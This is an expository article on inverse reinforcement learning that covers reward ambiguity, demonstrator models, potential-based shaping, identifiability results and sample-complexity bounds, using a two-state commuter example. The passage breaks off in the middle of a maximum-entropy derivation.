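# How reward ambiguity and data requirements grow with reward complexity in inverse reinforcement learning

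## Rewards, policies and what it means to recover one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations and actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. In IRL, an observer has the behaviour and must find the reward function. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the problem to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it its first formal treatment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts that economists had by then worked on nearly the same problem for more than a decade, under the name dynamic discrete choice.

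People want the reward for different reasons. Most adults can drive, but almost nobody can write the task down as a formula, so Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the trade-offs from an expert. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a health economist who might want to know how doctors weigh risk against benefit.

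More than one reward can usually explain the same behaviour. A commuter who goes to the office every morning might love the job, need the money or dislike being at home. Watching more mornings does not help, because each explanation predicts the same behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when unlimited data can only narrow it to a set of possible values. Here, the set of rewards that remains is the ambiguity of the problem. Real data is limited, and the number of samples needed to get close to that set is the sample complexity. Both depend on how complex a reward the observer is willing to consider.

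### Markov decision processes, and a world with two places

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Some papers use a fixed horizon, where the process ends after a set number of steps, instead of the discount or along with it.

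A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its value from state s is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards shrunk by the discount:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-function answers a slightly different question, namely what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards:

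Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V^π(s′) ].

This is one form of the Bellman equation, which splits a long-run total into the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions whose Q-value is highest when the agent acts optimally afterwards. V⋆ and Q⋆ are the value function and Q-function of such a policy.

A small example illustrates these quantities. There are two states, Home and Work, and two actions. "Stay" always keeps the agent in its current state, and "switch" always moves it to the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at Work and 0 for each step at Home, and the discount factor is 0.9. Only four policies are deterministic, so it is easy to evaluate them all.

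| Policy | Value from Home | Value from Work |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at Home, stay at Work | 9 | 10 |
| Switch at Home, switch at Work | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Stay at Home, stay at Work | 0 | 10 |
| Stay at Home, switch at Work | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to go to Work and stay there. Starting from Work, its discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Starting from Home, it earns nothing on the first step and then reaches Work, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Taking the wrong action once and then following the best policy lowers the return by 0.9 in either state. At Home, Q⋆(Home, stay) is 8.1, compared with 9 for switching. At Work, Q⋆(Work, switch) is 9.1, compared with 10 for staying.

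The last basic quantity is occupancy, the discounted number of times a policy visits each pair of state and action. For the best policy starting at Home, the pair (Home, switch) has occupancy 1 and the pair (Work, stay) has 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The policy's value is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward, which here is 9. Kang scales occupancies by 1 − γ so that they sum to one, which here gives 0.1 and 0.9. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave them unscaled and point out that occupancy is useful because it splits the evaluation of a policy into two steps. The first computes the occupancies, which doesn't involve the reward, and the second computes the value from them, which is linear in the reward.

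### Three models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. This assumption is the demonstrator model, and Skalse and Abate find that most of the IRL literature uses one of three such models.

The oldest model of the demonstrator is exact optimality, which Ng and Russell assume. The demonstrator takes only actions that maximise Q⋆(s, a), and may choose among tied actions with any probabilities. This model is simple but brittle. If the commuter dawdles at Home on a single morning, the model rules out the reward "1 per step at Work", even if that reward fits every other morning.

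A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q⋆(s, b)).

The sum runs over all actions b, and β > 0 sets how reliable the agent is. As β grows, the policy approaches an optimal one, and as β approaches zero, it becomes nearly uniform over the actions. In the Home and Work example, Q⋆ is 0.9 higher for the better action in both states, so the commuter takes that action about 71% of the time with β = 1 and about 99% with β = 5. Rawat and Rust note an oddity in this agent, which rates each action by the ordinary Q⋆, as if it would act optimally from the next step on, even though it can err again at that step.

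The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator removes that inconsistency. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this agent as maximising its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. At each state the agent visits, the bonus is α times the policy's entropy, H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. "Causal" means that the bonus covers only the agent's own choices. A bonus for the randomness of whole trajectories would also give the agent an incentive to seek uncertain outcomes, which would make the modelled agent risk-seeking.

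Kang derives the resulting policy by looking at one state at a time. Suppose action a is worth x(a) and the agent picks probabilities q to maximise Σ_a q(a) x(a) + α H(q). Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding to one, makes q(a) proportional to exp(x(a)/α), and the best attainable total is α log Σ_a exp(x(a)/α). This log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum: it is never below the largest x(a) and never above it by more than α times the logarithm of the number of actions. Putting it where the maximum stands in the Bellman equation gives a "soft" Q-function,

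Qˢ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ α log Σ_b exp(Qˢ(s′, b)/α) ],

and the policy is π(a | s) = exp(Qˢ(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Qˢ(s, b)/α).

The formula has the same shape as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in place of β. In the Home and Work world, the two models even agree when α = 1, and the commuter again does the right thing 71% of the time. They agree here only because both places offer the same choices. If Work has a second desk, so that there are two equally good ways to stay, the Boltzmann commuter at Home still sets off 71% of the time, since the best achievable total has not changed. The maximum-causal-entropy commuter sets off 81% of the time, because the second desk leaves more room for randomness at Work.

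The model has a second interpretation that doesn't require the agent to enjoy randomness. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent acts optimally, but each action also carries a private, momentary payoff that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if these payoffs are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the two interpretations yield the same policy and the same data, so we could not distinguish them from any record of states and actions.

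Both noisy models give every action some probability, so no mistake by the demonstrator can rule out a reward. They also make the frequency of each choice informative. If the demonstrator chooses one action over another 71% of the time, that frequency indicates how much better the action is, whereas an optimal demonstrator's choices reveal only which action is best.

### From a handful of features to neural networks

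An observer also has to choose a reward class, the set of candidate rewards. Reward classes in the literature have anywhere from a few adjustable weights to hundreds of millions.

Linear rewards, r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a), are one of the smaller classes of reward functions. The features φ are fixed in advance, and only the d weights θ are unknown. For driving, the features might be speed, distance to the next car and lane changes. Abbeel and Ng worked with this class. It is small because someone has already chosen what the reward can depend on, so no amount of data can recover a concern that no feature captures.

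Without features, the reward in a finite problem is written as a table. If the reward depends only on the state, the table needs one number per state, which is two in the Home and Work world. If it also depends on the action, so that the commute itself can be unpleasant, the table needs four numbers. If it depends on the next state too, the table needs eight.

That last step matters when the transition probabilities can change. One can average over next states and set r(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) ] without changing the value of any policy, but Skalse and Abate caution that the two rewards are equivalent only under one particular set of transition probabilities. Suppose the commuter gets 1 for each trip from Home that ends at Work. With a reliable train, the averaged reward for (Home, switch) is 1. If the train starts to fail half the time, the averaged reward should be 0.5, but a table that holds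 only the old average still lists 1.

History-dependent rewards form a still larger class. "Work is rewarded only if yesterday was spent at Home" is an ordinary preference, but a table over single transitions cannot represent it. Adding the memory to the state fixes this, but the table then grows exponentially with the length of the memory. Even this tiny world has 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 possible ten-step histories.

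A neural network's place in the ranking depends on its inputs. Over a small finite set of states and actions, a network can express nothing that a table cannot. Its flexibility matters when the states are images, road networks or text, where nobody could fill in a table. Early IRL methods used linear combinations of chosen features or simple nonlinear forms, which, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept them out of high-dimensional problems. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route choice in Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips. The recommended routes improved by 16 to 24% on the project's measure of quality, even though the model had more than three parameters per trip.

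### What "complexity" measures

This is partly because the number of parameters is often a poor measure of complexity. Suppose a linear reward has one feature for "at Work" and another for "not at Home". In a world with only those two places, the features are identical and only the sum of their weights matters, so there is one quantity to learn rather than two. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) either rules out such redundant directions by assumption or factors them out. Its error bounds for linear rewards then depend on an effective dimension, which compares how much the demonstrations vary with how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. This dimension is proportional to d in a deterministic environment with a correct demonstrator model, and can be larger otherwise.

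A second measure is the size of the function class, usually expressed as the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within some tolerance ε of one of them. For linear rewards with bounded weights and features, the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly as d log(1/ε), so at a fixed tolerance it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, d. For other classes, the two measures can differ. The family sin(θx) has a single parameter, but some choice of θ will match any pattern of plus and minus signs on arbitrarily many suitably placed points. A network with millions of weights may represent a much smaller class of functions than its parameter count suggests if training keeps the weights small.

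Description length, the length of the shortest program that computes a reward, applies to a single reward rather than a family. The description "1 at Work, 0 everywhere else" is still short in a city with a million places, where a table over states would need a million entries. Skalse and Abate cite 2018 impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann that use simplicity in this sense, for a learner that must infer the reward and the demonstrator's decision rule together. A bound in terms of d does not directly give a bound in terms of description length, or vice versa, so the claim that "complex rewards need more data" has no definite meaning until the measure of complexity is fixed.

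### Recovering, reproducing, transferring

How much ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result.

The most demanding goal is to recover the reward itself, which is necessary for learning what a person actually prefers. Success then means that the inferred reward is close to the true one, ignoring differences that never affect behaviour, such as a change of units.

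Reproducing the behaviour in the same environment is much easier. Gleave and Toyer explain that, with linear rewards, it is enough to find a policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the demonstrator's. Value is linear in those totals, so this policy has the same value as the demonstrator's under the true weights, whatever they are. Even a reward that gives no insight into the demonstrator's goals can reproduce the behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s), which scores each action by the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. For the maximum-causal-entropy commuter with α = 1, this gives −0.34 to switching at Home and staying at Work, and −1.24 to the two mistakes. An agent of the same type with this reward behaves identically to the commuter, although the reward does not value being at Work in itself.

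The third goal is transfer, which means acting well, or predicting what the demonstrator would do, in an environment that differs from the one in the data. This is usually the goal in economics. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market that inferred buyers' preferences under the country's very high tax on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effects of lower rates, for which there was little historical evidence.

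The empty reward r̂ fails badly if someone rewires the two actions, so that "switch" now keeps the commuter in place and "stay" moves them. Under the true reward, the optimal policy is to press "stay" once to get to Work and "switch" from then on, for a value of 9 as before. But under r̂, pressing "switch" at Home gives a reward of −0.34, the highest available, so an agent that maximises r̂ keeps pressing it. The agent never leaves Home, and its true value is zero.

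A narrower reward class would have prevented this. The reward r̂ depends on actions, so an observer who considered only rewards on states could not have proposed it, and would have correctly concluded that a step at Work is worth 1 more than a step at Home. But that conclusion depends on the restriction, which is right only because this commuter cares only about the place. If the commute itself had been unpleasant, the same restriction would have forced a wrong answer.

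### Demonstrations and samples of the dynamics

These problems use two kinds of data, demonstrations and samples of the dynamics. Demonstrations record what the agent did, as sequences of states and actions or, in Kang's set-up, as triples (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state. They never include the rewards. Samples of the dynamics record only what the world does after a given action in a given state. Demonstrations are much harder to collect because they need an expert, whereas anyone with a simulator can collect samples of the dynamics.

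Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations by supervised learning, uses only the first kind. IRL generally uses both, because predicting the behaviour a candidate reward would produce requires knowing where actions lead. Classic maximum-entropy methods assume the transition probabilities are known. Others estimate them first, and the methods Rawat and Rust call model-free use recorded transitions without building an explicit model.

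Demonstrations carry information about the dynamics only along the demonstrator's own path. An optimal commuter who starts at Home never tries "switch" at Work, so even a million recorded days would contain no evidence of where that action leads. If the observer knows the world is deterministic, a single experiment would show it. Sample-complexity results therefore count demonstrations and experiments separately, or fix one and count the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count expert trajectories and take the MDP as given, so their rates don't include the data needed to learn the dynamics.

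## 1964 to 2000: first proofs that behaviour does not determine the objective

With unlimited demonstrations and known transition probabilities, an observer knows exactly what the demonstrator does in every state it visits. Control engineers, economists and computer scientists each found that this knowledge still does not determine the objective, and for much the same reason.

### Kalman's inverse problem

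Rawat and Rust trace the engineers' version to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost. A linear controller sets a system's input to a fixed weighted sum of the quantities that describe the system. A quadratic cost is a weighted sum of the squares and products of those quantities and the square of the input. Engineers could already derive the best controller, which is linear, from such a cost, and Kalman asked the inverse question.

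A cart on a track has position x, velocity v and a push u that sets its acceleration. The controller u = −x − 2v brings the cart to rest at zero and minimises the total over time of x² + 2v² + u². It also minimises the total of x² + 2v² + 2cxv + u², for any c between about −1.4 and 1.4. Because 2xv is the rate at which x² changes, the extra term adds up to −c times the initial x² for every controller that brings the cart to rest at zero, so it doesn't affect which one is best. We therefore can't tell from the controller whether the objective penalises moving away from zero in itself.

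Assuming optimality does rule out some controllers. The controller u = −x − v also brings the cart to rest, but no cost of this kind makes it optimal, because working backwards from its weights gives a coefficient of −1 on v², which would reward speed. Engineers soon tried the same approach on people. They assumed that a human operator controls a machine optimally by some criterion, and tried to compute that criterion.

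### Payoffs that choices leave open

In economics, Rust showed in 1994 that data on choices do not generally determine the payoffs in dynamic discrete choice models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what additional information is needed to determine them. The observer in their model knows how often people choose each action in each state and how the state then changes, but not the payoffs or the private shocks added to them.

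If the observer also knows the distribution of the shocks, they can infer from the choice frequencies how much more each alternative is worth than a reference alternative, counting future consequences. With Gumbel shocks of unit scale, this difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a commuter who chooses one action 71% of the time and the other 29% values the first 0.9 more than the second. Splitting that 0.9 into differences in immediate reward and future value is harder.

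Magnac and Thesmar prove that observed choices determine the remaining payoffs uniquely once the observer fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution, and the present and future payoffs of the reference alternative. They also prove that any other values for these would fit the same data, with different payoffs for everything else. For example, a model of a person who ignores the future, with a discount factor of zero, can always reproduce the choices of one who plans ahead, a point they credit to Charles Manski. Assuming a known final period, or a state that nobody can leave, does not solve the problem. Some outside knowledge does help, such as knowing that an alternative has the same current value in two different states. The discount factor then usually follows from a single linear equation.

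Researchers commonly set the payoff of the reference action to zero in every state. This is harmless in a one-off choice, because adding 5 to the payoff of every action doesn't affect the choice between them. In a sequence of choices, adding 5 to the payoff of every action at Work makes Work a better place to go. Setting the reference payoff to zero everywhere therefore assumes that the reference action is equally good in every state.

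The Home and Work world shows how much depends on this. Take the maximum-causal-entropy commuter again, with α = 1, and an observer who knows α and the discount factor. Kang gives a procedure for recovering the reward. Write a₀ for the reference action, with payoff zero. The soft value of each state then solves

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a₀ ],

which contains nothing unknown except V. The remaining rewards follow from r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ].

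With "stay" as the reference action, V is 12.41 at Home and 3.41 at Work, and the reward for switching at Home is −0.34 + 12.41 − 0.9 × 3.41 = 9. The table compares the result with the true reward and with the reward the observer would recover with "switch" as the reference.

| Action | True reward | "Stay" set to zero | "Switch" set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Home | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Switch at Home | 0 | 9 | 0 |
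| Stay at Work | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Switch at Work | 1 | −9 | 0 |

The rewards in all three columns predict the same commuter behaviour, including the 71%. In the middle column, the commuter loves the trip to the office, hates leaving and gets nothing from being at the office. In the last column, the commuter doesn't care about travel, slightly dislikes Home and slightly likes Work.

Kang calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction" because the model can still fit any choice frequencies, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong value gives wrong rewards even when the fit is perfect. Both are right, but the second point matters more for learning what the commuter likes. The assumption is sometimes credible. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction who, unlike the commuter, can always quit, and it is reasonable to assume that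 quitting gives zero reward whichever episode they have reached.

### The potential-shaping theorem

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) approached the problem through reward design. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add extra rewards to speed up training, which is called shaping. For example, when a system is learning to balance a pole on a cart, penalising the pole's tilt gives it useful information long before the first crash (Brown University slides, 2024). But a careless bonus can make unintended behaviour more rewarding than the intended behaviour. If a designer adds a bonus of 2 for each arrival at Work, travelling back and forth forever is worth 14.7 from Work, compared with 10 for staying there.

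The theorem identifies the safe bonuses. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a, s′) by

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one in every environment. With any other kind of added bonus, there is some environment and some original reward for which a worse policy becomes optimal.

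To prove the first half, add up the bonuses along any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain, and the second shrinks to zero as T grows if Φ is bounded. So the value of every policy from state s falls by Φ(s), whatever the agent does. Every Q-value in state s also falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same. The cart's extra cost vanished for the same reason, with cx² as the potential.

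The gaps between Q-values also stay the same, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator keeps exactly the same choice probabilities. So does a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, because its bonus for randomness depends on the policy, not on the reward, and the same cancellation applies.

For the second half, suppose a bonus F does not have this form. If F pays different amounts for two actions that make the same move, construct an environment with both actions, and let the original reward slightly favour the one with the smaller bonus. Adding F then reverses the choice. Otherwise F depends only on s and s′. Pick any state z and define

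Φ(s) = −F(s, z) − γF(z, z)/(1 − γ),

which is minus the total bonus for going from s to z and staying there. A little algebra gives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = F(s, z) + γF(z, z) − γF(s′, z). Since F does not come from a potential, this must differ from F(s, s′) for some pair of states. In other words, going from s to s′ and then to z collects a different bonus from going straight to z and waiting there a step. An environment that offers both routes, with an original reward that slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus, again lets F reverse the choice. (If some of these states coincide, comparing loops that repeat forever gives the same result.)

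If Home has a potential of 0 and Work a potential of 10, switching at Home gives a reward of 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, and staying there gives 0. At Work, staying gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and leaving gives 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. Switching at Home is therefore worth 9 in total, compared with 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for waiting a step first. Staying at Work is worth 0 in total, compared with −9 + 8.1 = −0.9 for leaving and then returning. The best policy is still to go to Work and stay, and a single mistake still lowers the total by 0.9 in either place, even though staying at Work no longer gives any reward.

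With other potentials, the shaped reward gives no indication of the motive. The course notes *Reward Shaping* include the case where the potential is the optimal value function, which is 9 at Home and 10 at Work. The shaped reward is then 0 for the right action and −0.9 for the wrong one in both places. Using the soft value function instead gives the empty reward log π(a | s), which is therefore also a shaped version of the true reward.

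### The same missing numbers

The shaped reward with potentials 0 and 10 is exactly the one the observer got by setting "stay" to zero. This is no coincidence. Suppose the observer sets the reference payoff to zero when it is really r(s, a₀). For a shaped reward to pay zero for that action in every state, the potential must satisfy

Φ(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ E[ Φ(s′) | s, a₀ ].

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the reference action, so the potential is the value of taking that action forever. Staying forever is worth 0 at Home and 10 at Work. Switching forever is worth 4.74 from Home and 5.26 from Work, and those potentials give the last column of the table. The economist's normalisation selects one of the possible potentials, and it gives the right reward only if the reference action's true payoff is zero in every state.

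A reward table with |S| states and |A| actions has |S| × |A| entries. Rawat and Rust note that a policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state add to one. This leaves one number per state missing, which is what a potential contains and what a reference action supplies. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that shaping is the only ambiguity for this noisy demonstrator when the dynamics and discount factor are fixed. For unrestricted tables, the number of undetermined quantities therefore equals the number of states, which is two for the commuter and a million for a city with a million places.

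In the economists' problem, Magnac and Thesmar also treat the discount factor and the shock distribution as unknown. Skalse and colleagues later extended the 1999 theorem, for optimal policies, to all transformations that leave behaviour unchanged in a given task, including some that are not shaping. Even rewards that differ only by a shaping term averaged over next states can lead to different behaviour if the transition probabilities change.

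### Inequalities for an optimal demonstrator

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 paper with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal.

Its basic case is a reward that depends only on the state. In the Home and Work world, this restriction is enough to recover the noisy commuter's reward up to a constant, because shaping with different potentials for Home and Work would make the reward depend on the action. Observing an exactly optimal demonstrator gives less information about the reward.

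Write the reward as a vector r with one entry per state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and P_a the matrix for taking action a everywhere. The policy's values satisfy v = r + γP_π v, so v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no single change of action improves on it. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the current reward drops out of this comparison because it is the same whichever action the agent takes. What remains is P_π v ≥ P_a v for every action a, and substituting for v gives

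(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

There is one inequality for each state and each alternative action, and the observer knows everything in it except r.

If two rewards satisfy these inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either one. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. The cone always contains the zero reward and every other constant reward, because all policies are equally good when the reward is the same everywhere.

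For the commuter who goes to Work and stays, v is 10r(Work) at Work and r(Home) + 9r(Work) at Home, and both inequalities reduce to r(Work) ≥ r(Home). For a commuter who switches every time, one inequality requires Work to be at least as good as Home and the other requires the reverse, so only constant rewards fit. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) separates problems like the second, where no reward makes the policy strictly better than its alternatives, from those where infinitely many do. It also lists a case in which only the zero reward fits, but that case cannot occur with a discount factor below 1, because constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities.

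To choose one reward from the cone, Ng and Russell maximised the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one, summed over all states. They subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour simple rewards with many zeros. They also capped the size of each reward so that the gap could not grow without limit. The result is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently.

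Suppose the example also includes a Café, the commuter can go directly from any place to any other, and the commuter always goes to Work and stays there. The inequalities require only that Work be at least as good as Home and the Café, without ranking those two. With rewards capped at 1 in size, the programme gives Work 1 and the other two −1 each if λ is below 1.5. Between 1.5 and 3 it gives Work 1 and the others 0, and above 3 it returns the zero reward again. If the commuter in fact likes the Café almost as much as Work and can't stand Home, none of these rewards reflects that, and more observations of the same behaviour would not help.

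Komanduru and Honorio describe the two criteria as choices made to get a unique solution. An optimal demonstrator acts the same way whether the gap is large or small, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer a large one. The preference for zeros is easier to interpret. Rawat and Rust report a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir that the method picks the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. In effect, the observer assumes in advance that the demonstrator cares about few things. That works well for a commuter who cares only about Work, but the richer the demonstrator's real preferences, the more of the answer comes from the prior.

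## 2004 to 2014: first bounds on how much data a reward class needs

Earlier proofs showed that even unlimited data does not determine the reward. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng asked about limited data and got a clear answer by not trying to recover the reward. Their learner only has to do as well as the expert, whatever the expert's reward is. Economists soon asked, similarly, how many of a shopper's purchases an observer must see to predict the next one.

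### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng use linear rewards on k features of the state, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of its k expected feature totals:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

The value of π is then w·μ(π), so a policy that matches the expert's totals has the same value as the expert's policy, whatever w is. If the totals differ by a vector of Euclidean length ε, the values differ by at most ε, because w has length at most 1. Both results hold even if the expert is not optimal.

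Policies with equal totals can behave differently. Suppose the commuter in the Home and Work world starts at Home and switches at every step, the features are "at Home" and "at Work", and the discount factor is 0.9. Some very different policies have the same totals as this one. The last column counts discounted trips, which are not a feature.

| Policy, starting at Home | Home | Work | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
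| Switch at every step | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 |
| Toss a coin once: 47% stay at Home forever, 53% go to Work and stay | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.53 |
| At every step, choose Work next with probability 53% | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.01 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can produce the second policy. It starts with any policy, then finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. The learner then picks one policy from the collection at random and sticks with it. If the first policy is to stay at Home forever, the commuter spends less time at Home and more at Work than that policy does, so the weights favour Work and the next policy is to go to Work and stay there. Mixing these two policies in the right proportion matches the commuter's totals, and the algorithm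 stops.

The weights it used give Work a higher reward than Home, but the inequalities from 2000 showed that rewards on places make constant switching optimal only if Work and Home have equal rewards. The weights only point from the policies already tried towards the expert, and Abbeel and Ng guarantee nothing about them.

The learned reward weights can still look sensible. In a driving simulator, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner imitated each style from its two-minute recording. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 when the driver was polite and +0.234 when the driver tried to hit other cars. But the polite driver also preferred the middle lane to the left lane, and the learned weights for those lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

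### From features to demonstrations

In practice, the learner estimates the expert's totals by averaging over m demonstrations. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 has a probability of at most 2exp(−2τ²m) of missing the true mean by more than τ. A discounted feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1, as the inequality requires.

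The chance that at least one of the k averages misses by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m), which is k times the bound for one average. This is at most δ when m is at least log(2k/δ)/(2τ²). So far, k appears only inside a logarithm, because each demonstration provides data on all the features at once.

The larger dependence on k comes from the next step. Abbeel and Ng want the vector of errors to have Euclidean length at most ε/2, which leaves half the tolerance for the algorithm itself. A vector of k errors can be √k times as long as its largest entry, so each total has to be accurate to within ε/(2√k). Substituting τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k) gives

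m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With this many demonstrations, the learner's value is within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states does not appear in the formula.

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the factor of k by measuring the error in a different norm. Suppose there are 100 features and every total is off by 0.1. The error vector has Euclidean length √100 × 0.1 = 1. But weights that add up to 1 only take an average of these errors, so the value can be off by at most 0.1. What matters is the largest single error, which is the max norm, and the union bound already controls that. Their condition is

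m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where ε′ is ε/3 if the learner makes no other approximations. The table shows both bounds for a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 (when values can reach 10) and 95% confidence.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,750 | 7,900 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 14,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,100,000 | 19,100 |

The second bound is worse when there are few features because it splits the tolerance three ways instead of two and lets features range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which makes each average harder to estimate. Syed and Schapire believed, after talking to Abbeel, that their bound also applies to the 2004 algorithm. If so, the factor of k comes from how Abbeel and Ng derived their bound, not from how much data the algorithm needs.

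Both numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99. By their formula, about 100,000 demonstrations guarantee a value within 10% of the largest possible one, but in the experiment a few were enough to get close to the expert. Telling the algorithm in advance which features had non-zero weights reduced the number further. Halving the tolerance quadruples both numbers, a rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved on in 2026 for entropy-regularised IRL with linear rewards.

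Syed and Schapire's bound grows logarithmically with the number of features, so giving each place in a city of a million places its own feature raises the number of demonstrations only to about 31,500. But the bound assumes a cap on the sum of the weights. A reward of 1 at Work and 0 elsewhere satisfies the cap, but somebody who cares about half a million places, at up to 1 each, could need weights that add up to 500,000. If the weights add up to W, the same argument needs totals that are W times as accurate, and therefore W² times as many demonstrations. The logarithmic bound therefore covers people with a few strong preferences or many weak ones, but not people with many strong ones.

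Syed and Schapire also changed the goal, treating learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the expert. In each round, the learner computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight away from features on which that policy beats the expert and towards those on which it falls short. If the learner knows which features are good and which are bad, it can end up better than the expert. For example, if a driver goes more slowly than necessary and keeps too close to other cars, the learner can improve on both. The method also works without demonstrations, finding the policy that does best under the least favourable weights. Because the imaginary opponent chooses the final weights, there is even less reason to treat them as the expert's.

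### Choosing one policy by maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that feature matching had replaced one ambiguity with another, since many policies can fit the same feature totals just as many rewards can fit the same policy. They proposed choosing the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the totals, because any other choice would favour some paths without support from the totals.

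Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path ζ. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to the average of f(ζ) being equal to the demonstrated average and the probabilities adding up to one. Each feature contributes one constraint, and each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier θᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives, in a deterministic world,

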